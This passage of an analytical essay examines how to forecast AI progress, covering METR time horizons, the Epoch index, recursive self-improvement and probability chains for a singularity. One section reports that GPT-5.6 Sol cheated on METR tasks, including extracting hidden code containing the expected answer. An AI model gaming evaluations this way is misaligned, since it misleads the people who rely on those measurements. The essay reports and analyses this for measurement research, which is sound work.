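The calculation so far treats the 12 hours as exact. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches a month in November 2027 when starting from 5 hours, and in July 2026 when starting from 66 hours. The July date has passed, and the best reported horizon several months later was only about a week, so 66 hours now looks too high.

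The interval is wide because METR has few tasks hard enough. For Anthropic's next leading system, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. As The Decoder reports, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements in that range are unstable. The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

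Small changes in the set of tasks can therefore change the result a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, though Anthropic told METR it had not. Excluding them lowers the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model scored very well on a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Starting from the lower figure delays the projected date of a one-working-month horizon by about 0.7 of a doubling, or three months.

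Better performance on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and raises the estimated success rate on long tasks. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation, which until March 2026 included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the term lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the doubling times from January do not. The correction lowered the horizons of older systems by less, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer.

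The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend even more on how METR handles the data. In June 2026 METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how the evaluators score such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
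| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is almost four doublings short of a working month under the strictest rule for scoring cheating, but already well past a working month under the most lenient. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which is sensible for somebody who wants to know what work the system can do. But METR called none of the three figures robust.

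The required success rate matters more than most of these problems. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that 50% is a low bar, since reliability is the main weakness of these systems. An 80% horizon of 70 minutes would have to double 7.2 times to reach a working month. If it doubles every 131 days, as METR's finding of similar trends at both success rates suggests it might, it will reach that length in August 2028, more than a year after the 50% horizon does. One of the metric's main developers, in a list of its limitations published by METR (2026), notes that some work is not worth automating below a success rate of 98%. The present data are insufficient to estimate a horizon at that level. Measuring one at 99% would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

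All these errors are present before the forecast begins, and they add to the error that usually grows as a forecast extends further ahead.

### The Epoch index as a second measure

A forecaster can check whether METR's tasks are misleading by using different ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on Astra. The points have no meaning outside the index, so a forecaster can't convert them directly into hours.

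*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that among the systems METR has measured, a gain of about five points on Epoch's scale goes with one doubling of the 80% horizon. In September 2026 Epoch put the recent pace at 14 points a year. At that pace, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023.

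The match is less impressive than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the two measures on the same systems. If both rise steadily, the conversion will make them agree. The index does add evidence that the rise isn't limited to METR's 228 tasks. If METR had just happened to choose tasks that suited recent systems, we would have no reason to expect steady progress on a broad collection of other tests over the same years.

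Agreement between the two measures can't reveal an error they share. Both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and developers train their systems on such tasks, so both measures could overstate progress.

The measures are more informative when they disagree. Marcus cites a graph by Naam on which Mythos Preview was close to the trend of the Epoch index, although the model's time horizon had caused alarm. Anthropic's version of the index showed a large jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses two explanations that would make the jump less significant. Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large model, in which case progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. Anthropic may also have tuned its systems more closely to its internal tests than to Epoch's independent ones. A forecaster who saw only the time horizon or only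 Anthropic's index would have had little reason to consider either explanation.

People use these trends to support claims that need very different amounts of evidence. Predicting that the measured horizon will keep rising for a year requires fairly little. Predicting that AI systems will complete month-long projects in real workplaces requires much more, and predicting that AI research will accelerate itself requires evidence that no benchmark trend can supply.

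### Whether the measure will keep rising

The best reason to expect another year of growth is that the trend has continued for seven years, through several changes in how developers build their systems, and METR found it unbroken in November 2026. One cause of the trend is also still producing gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. This training suits METR's tasks well because a program can check them too.

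This forecast also leaves a lot of room for error. The horizon would multiply by 3.6 in a year at the slowest of the three rates and by 17 at the fastest, and it would stay flat only if progress stopped.

One objection to extrapolating is that the causes of the trend may weaken. If part of the acceleration since 2024 came from giving reinforcement learning a growing share of computing power, that effect will end once the share is large, much as falling child mortality stopped speeding up population growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress in AI methods has historically depended on growing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow the growth of computing power. METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth hasn't slowed, but early data from a logistic curve rarely show where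 it will level off.

The measure also changes. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A forecast of whether the horizon will pass 100 hours should therefore specify the set of tasks.

These objections affect the pace more than the direction. It seems reasonable to assign a probability of about 0.95 to the best published 50% horizon being higher in November 2027 than a year earlier. Much of the remaining 0.05 covers the possibility that METR stops publishing comparable figures. The pace is harder to forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a METR researcher's prediction for the end of 2026, made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The median was 24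 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours soon afterwards, and the figure of a working week in November is already near the top of that range.

### From benchmark tasks to real projects

Kwa and colleagues wrote that if their results generalise to real software work, then within five years AI systems will be capable of automating many software tasks that take people a month. Most of the disagreement about this extrapolation is over whether the results will generalise.

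Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He lists ways METR's tasks differ from real ones, most of which Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged. In METR's tasks, a program scores the result, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative.

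The complaint about timing is only a limited objection to the trend. The best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of about 200. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that mainly affects the long tasks would matter more. Cunningham, who works at METR, has raised this possibility because METR timed people on so few long tasks.

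The complaint about realism is more serious. According to METR's list of limitations, most month-long work requires collaboration, but all of METR's tasks are self-contained. It isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. The system might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their systems succeed at tasks their own staff give them. He estimates that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for factors such as ambiguous requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

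If a gap of that size stayed constant, its only effect would be a delay. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 1.8 years at 131 days each. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings, so OpenAI's real-work horizon would reach a month in early 2030 if it grew as fast as the benchmark horizon. METR offers some support for assuming a constant gap. In other kinds of work, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, but with similar exponential growth.

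Naam thinks the gap is widening. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's figures for real research tasks as flat. In November, with more data, he found that the 80% horizon had grown between June and October, but much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, the early 2030 date is too soon, and the benchmark has been measuring something that matters less and less to employers.

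His evidence also has weaknesses. It covers less than a year, and the tasks changed from month to month. Staff who see a system improve may give it harder or vaguer work, so its success rate could stay level while its ability rose. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures on short tasks. For Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks, it nearly doubles if failures on tasks under 15 minutes are removed. In an office, many such failures may come from unclear instructions, which a longer conversation would fix. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this, but nobody knows exactly how large it should be.

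Newsroom America's report on METR's November update says that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are hard to train for with reinforcement learning because no program can check the results. Month-long projects usually include some tasks of this kind, such as deciding what the project should be.

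A forecaster should give a claim about real-world capability a lower probability and later dates than a claim about benchmark performance. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

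The date is consistent with METR's trend. Three working months are about 500 hours, and at the three doubling times, AI systems would reach that horizon between May 2027 and December 2028. The cautious wording is appropriate because the calculation has so many uncertain steps, but like "a substantial chance" it gives no probability, so nobody will be able to score the forecast in mid-2028.

### Whether AI research will accelerate itself

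If AI systems could do month-long research projects, they could work on better AI systems. Good described this feedback loop, which writers on AI now call recursive self-improvement. The straight line on METR's chart doesn't show how strong the loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, for instance because researchers were very productive to begin with. Self-amplification can also start before any acceleration is visible.

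Cunningham and colleagues work out what the loop would need. They use elasticities, which measure how many per cent one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. If *a* is the elasticity for the direct effect, *b* is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms, and *c* is the elasticity of research output with respect to capability, progress accelerates without any extra staff or computing power when:

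*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls unless companies keep adding people and machines. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up even if companies add neither. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, the total can stay below 1 with no human researchers left, so Good was too confident when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

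Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each extra point on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that a point has recently added about 9%. Over ten points, which take about nine months at the recent pace, gains of 9% a point make research about 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% would make it about 4 times as productive. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

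The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development comes from METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR examined internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

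Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing, along with the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it found no bottlenecks. The speed-up is also clear only when unreleased models are included. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

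Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace doesn't establish that the feedback loop will run away, because weaker feedback can also speed up progress for a while. The outcome depends on whether the next gain in capability will add more to the pace than the last one did, which is hard to judge from one year of data.

Cunningham and colleagues name several things that could weaken the loop. AI systems may lack the judgment to choose promising ideas, in which case human researchers would still limit progress. Experiments need computing power no matter how clever their designer is. AI may also improve mainly at optimising programs that a computer can score, without getting better at other research.

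An experiment by METR gives some idea of how far even that narrow ability had developed by mid-2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The models started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so further gains were hard to find. But even in AI research with a clear score, where the case for automation should be strongest, people were better value at larger budgets.

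Some forecasts build in acceleration. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. The group's timelines model allows each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. A reasonable argument for this, which METR also mentions in its list of limitations, is that a system that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks. The horizon would therefore have to become infinite at some point, and steady doubling never reaches infinity.

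But the date depends almost entirely on how quickly the doublings shorten. Suppose the first takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take 131/0.1 = 1,310 days, or 3.6 years. If each takes 5% less, the total is 7.2 years, and if each takes 2% less, it is 18 years. Like the doomsday equation, this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. According to METR's list, changing the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures model moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050. There are hardly any data for setting that parameter, and METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than one that becomes infinite.

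A forecaster's probability for self-accelerating AI research therefore mostly reflects her estimates of a few quantities that outsiders can't measure. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without revealing much, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, anyone could recalculate the 9% each year and see whether it was approaching 15%.

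## Giving a probability to an event that has never happened

Smarter-than-human machines have never been built, so a forecaster has no past cases to plot. She can instead break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask how long people usually take to achieve something for the first time. Both methods easily produce a number, but that number can depend more on how she sets up the calculation than on what she knows about machines.

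### Nielsen's chain

Nielsen set out to find which probabilities of a Singularity a reasonable person could defend. He describes it as three events, each of which requires the one before:

- A: People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: Those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: The world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

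The probability of C is then:

P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A)

P(B|A) is the probability that B happens given that A does. For each step, Nielsen gives the widest range of probabilities he thinks a reasonable person could hold, and a narrower range for moderate people, without arguing for particular values.

| Step | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
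| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.51 |

The lowest product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500, and the highest is 0.9³, or about 0.73. People with moderate estimates get products between roughly 1% and 50%.

Nielsen rules out more extreme values because he thinks nobody has the knowledge to justify them. Giving A a probability of 0.01 would require deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that intelligence may depend on quantum effects, but Nielsen believes even Penrose would admit that parts of his argument are speculative. A probability of 0.99 leaves too little room for an unknown obstacle, or for a collapse of civilisation in the next hundred years, which Nielsen thinks has at least a few per cent chance.

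He wrote the essay partly to assess other people's opinions. He concludes that those who call the Singularity nonsense should either treat it as a serious possibility or give a careful argument that it won't happen.

The definitions affect the result too. Nielsen later regretted the phrase "utterly unrecognizable" and explained that C meant people being superseded as the most intelligent beings on Earth. If B happens, that has more or less happened already, so P(C|B) should be close to 1. The widest range for the whole chain then becomes 0.01 to 0.81, with a lower end five times as high as before.

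### Splitting a step

An anonymous commenter under the essay noticed that the answer depends on the number of steps. Suppose we split one step in two by adding, between B and C, the step that the new machines take any interest in humanity and the physical world. If a reasonable person may give each half anything from 0.2 to 0.9, the two together range from 0.04 to 0.81, whereas Nielsen allowed 0.2 to 0.9 for the undivided step. The commenter also proposed a chain of more than seven steps, including suitable hardware, suitable software, someone with permission to combine them, and a trial long enough for the machine to learn. With seven steps at 0.1 to 0.9 each, the product ranges from one in ten million to 0.48. The sceptic's lowest reasonable estimate has therefore fallen from one in 500 to one in ten million without any new evidence about AI.

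Nielsen replied that splitting a step can't change its probability. If C requires the new step B′, then P(C|B) equals P(C|B′) × P(B′|B) in any consistent set of probabilities. Someone who thinks the undivided step has a probability of at least 0.2 must therefore give the two halves probabilities that multiply to at least 0.2. The commenter made a similar calculation, showing that if A has a probability of at least 0.1 and consists of three equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of at least 0.46.

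Nielsen also found that part of the long chain implied a probability below 0.01 that anybody would get a human-level AI working, even after somebody had invented the software for one. He thought no reasonable person could believe that, since people have hardly ever suppressed an important technology for long. (The commenter offered nuclear weapons as a partial exception.) While preparing the essay, Nielsen had tried several detailed chains for A, and none gave a probability much below 0.1 unless it included an implausible number.

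His reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't justify his ranges, because probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. The ranges came from a general rule that people without deep insight should avoid extreme probabilities, and nobody can apply that rule both to a whole step and to each of its parts. A forecaster who applies it to every step of a chain will get a lower answer the more steps she lists.

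Professional forecasters have made this mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these chances to get 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. A 2% event sometimes happens, but the calculation had a flaw that was visible beforehand. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that the doubts about him were at least partly wrong, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it looked at the start.

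Nielsen's sceptic has to make the same adjustment. If she gives A a low probability because she suspects that computers can't think, she has to estimate P(B|A) on the assumption that this suspicion is wrong, so she can't simply count the same doubt again against B.

The remedy is to estimate each step from its own evidence. For A, she can use the trends in measured AI capability, the long history of missed predictions, and the fact that brains already do what the machine would have to do. For B, she needs evidence about how much better AI makes AI research, such as the figures Cunningham and colleagues collected. For C, she can look at how quickly earlier technologies spread. If the evidence for a step justifies a probability of 0.97, she should use it, even if it sounds immodest.

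She should also add other routes to the same outcome, because a single chain gives too low a probability whenever the event could happen in another way. Another commenter pointed out that intelligent software wouldn't have to exceed the human range to change the world, because people could copy it in moments and run it faster than a brain. Suppose the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6, B given A 0.4, and C given B 0.7, so the chain comes to about 0.17. The probability of human-level machines without rapid self-improvement (A without B) is 0.36. If those machines would transform the world with a probability of 0.3, this route adds about 0.11, and her total rises to 0.28.

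A third commenter doubted that chains help at all. When people estimate the probability of an event and then of each step leading to it, the product of the steps rarely matches their first answer. People also avoid extreme numbers, and each added step compounds that error, so he recommended asking only for the probability of the whole event.

Direct estimates have their own bias, because a detailed story can sound more likely than a plain one. In a 1983 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although its event could happen only if the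 first group's did. A forecaster is better off making both a direct estimate and a chain, and finding out why they differ.

Even a careful estimate built from a chain of steps may not show how uncertain those steps are. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates the risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when the steps are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose each of three steps has a probability of either 0.4 or 0.004, and a forecaster thinks the two values are equally likely at each step, whatever the values of the other steps. Each step then averages 0.202, and the product is about 0.8%. But in seven of the eight possible combinations the risk is below 0.1%, and in the eighth it is 6.4%. For a single bet, 0.8% is still the right number, but the spread shows that learning more about even one step could change the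 forecaster's estimate a great deal.

### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's doubts

The argument that Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello attacked in 2012 has the same structure as Nielsen's chain. Chalmers set it out in full in a 2010 article, allowing centuries for human-level AI, then decades for AI above the human level and decades more for superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters".

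Chalmers defines a defeater narrowly, as anything that prevents people or machines from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He anticipates the complaint that the argument would be nearly empty if the condition about defeaters meant only "unless something stops it". A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would count as defeaters, because each would prevent the outcome without refuting the argument. A discovery that intelligence can't go much beyond the human level would not count, because it would refute the argument by showing that the capacity had never existed.

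Chalmers's conclusion is therefore a projection. To turn it into a forecast, a reader has to multiply its probability absent defeaters by the probability that no defeater occurs. Chalmers considers defeaters the most serious obstacle, and he thinks the most likely ones are motivational, such as people deciding not to build the machines or preventing others from building them. If a reader gives the conclusion a 50% chance absent defeaters, and thinks there is a 40% chance that people will stop the process, her forecast is 30%.

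Chalmers gives his own probability for only part of the argument. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", though he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His main aim was to make critics say which premise they reject. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the replies to his article, and only three of them engaged with the argument in detail.

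The last premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. He doubts them because small differences between designers can lead to very different results. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance.

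Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. The thesis has to hold through a long series of improvements, and one early case is poor evidence for that. Using him as the example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

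Thorstad is willing to grant human-level AI for the sake of argument. He doubts that machine intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours, and he gives five reasons:

- The claim is extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold.
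- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be made as fast as anyone likes, but the rest can't be sped up at all, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
- Growth eventually runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and two other fields, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

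He concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis, and gives no figure.

The second reason is strong but incomplete. Moore's law continued for those decades because companies kept adding researchers and money. If AI systems can do research, companies can add researchers by buying computers. Whether that would be enough depends on the elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which can't be inferred from falling productivity alone.

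The fifth has become weaker. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and said that nobody had done so. METR's time horizon is a candidate, but it has risen exponentially only because METR measures it in hours. The same progress counted in doublings would be a straight line. Chalmers similarly concedes that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. We also don't know whether a system with twice the horizon is twice as good at designing AI.

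A forecaster persuaded by Thorstad should sharply lower her probability for intelligence orders of magnitude above ours, but she has much less reason to lower it for machines that are moderately better than people at most work. A process that stalls after making machines ten times as productive as people could still transform an economy, even though it would fall short of the intelligence explosion he criticises.

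### Counting years of failure

A forecaster can estimate the probability from the failures so far, without judging individual steps. The usual starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

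Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies this to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If research began in 1956 and each year counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. To get the chance of success within sixteen years, we multiply the chances of failure:

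65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

This is about 0.80, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

Davidson presents this calculation to criticise it. The rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

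Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first attempt. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability someone starts with before considering further evidence, and this one uses a little information about how long ambitious projects tend to take. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, in the simplest version the chance for the next year falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years without success. Davidson's central value for *N* is 300, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years.

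He estimates *N* by comparing AGI with other projects. In an example with made-up numbers, researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which implies a first-year chance of 1/61. He also considers how often a research field achieves an ambitious goal and how often a technology transforms work. He settles on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, though he calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

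The start date matters much less when the first-year chance is low. The Laplace figures below are Davidson's, and the last column follows from his formula.

| First year counted | Failures by 2020 | AGI by 2036, Laplace's rule | AGI by 2036, first-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 220 | 7% | 3% |
| 1956 | 64 | 20% | 4% |
| 2000 | 20 | 43% | 5% |

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello dated the start of AI to Aristotle, which gives well over two thousand failures and lowers the probability from Laplace's rule to below 1%. A forecaster can therefore change the rule's answer a great deal by choosing when to start counting.

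Her estimate still depends on how she defines an attempt. Besides counting calendar years, Davidson counts attempts by growth in researchers' total work and in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more attempts fit into the years before 2036. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% for researchers' work and 15% for computing power. He weights the three equally, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gets 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

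He calculates that if the chance of AGI in the first year was 1/300, 64 years without it lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. For someone who expected AGI to take centuries, past failures are therefore weak evidence that AI will keep failing. A forecaster who thought the chance by 2036 was far below 5% must have had other reasons for pessimism and should state them.

The method's main weakness is that it ignores almost everything we know. It treats each year as a trial and records only that AGI didn't arrive. Counting calendar years from 1956, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in the next year at 1/66 at the start of 2020 and 1/72 at the start of 2026. The chance fell even though machines learned to hold conversations and write working programs in those years. Davidson acknowledges that the framework excludes evidence about how close AGI is, and that some people consider this the most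 important evidence. He intends the result as a starting point that other evidence should change.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model with diagrams. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability that affects all the later ones. Davidson's report had already offered an answer, which is that the attempts are only a way to generate a spread of probabilities over how much time or effort AGI will take, and one can judge that spread directly. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly probabilities in these models were within a factor of two of those in his original model. This addresses the concern that treating AGI development like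 a lottery is unrealistic, but the forecaster still has to choose a probability for the first year.

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen ask an easier question in *Predicting AGI: What can we say when we know so little?* (2013). According to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they predict when we will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when it will arrive. They compare this to forecasting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, not when it will take off.

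They argue for a Pareto distribution, which gives a lot of probability to short waits and some to extremely long ones. In its simplest form, if people have already waited *t* years, the chance that the wait ends within the next *k* years is *k*/(*t* + *k*). Counting from 1956, *t* was 57 when they wrote, which gives a 15% chance within ten years, a 50% chance within 57, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 500. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would give about a 1% chance within ten years. Someone who believes the Pareto distribution has more reason to prepare for an early arrival than someone who believes the bell curve, even without expecting one.

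This formula is almost the same as Laplace's, so it depends on the start date in the same way. But it is useful to ask when a better method will become available. It isn't clear that one is available yet, since changing one uncertain parameter can still move the dates in the AI Futures model by about two decades.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

Forecasters have also applied these methods to the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't rely on the resulting probabilities. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate.

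A probability can be based on a reference class, an accepted theory, or personal judgment. A reference class is a set of comparable past events. Insurers have one for drivers, but nobody has one for species that built machines more intelligent than themselves. Astronomers can calculate whether a known asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand how it moves, but no comparable theory describes how advanced AI would affect a society. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think amounts to speculation that looks like measurement when written as a percentage.

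A record of success can show that a forecaster's judgment is good, but nobody can build such a record for extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of extinction this century and another gives 5%. If humanity survives, the first gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.95, so a century of evidence would favour the first by a factor of only 1.05. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Yet the two estimates could justify very different laws. Forecasters do disagree by about this much. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records and 3% among AI specialists.

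Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company facing a costly ban could fairly ask for more than an average of some experts' intuitions.

Molly Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She objects to dismissing all forecasts of rare or distant events in systems that aren't "purely physical". She argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that such forecasts can complement scenario planning.

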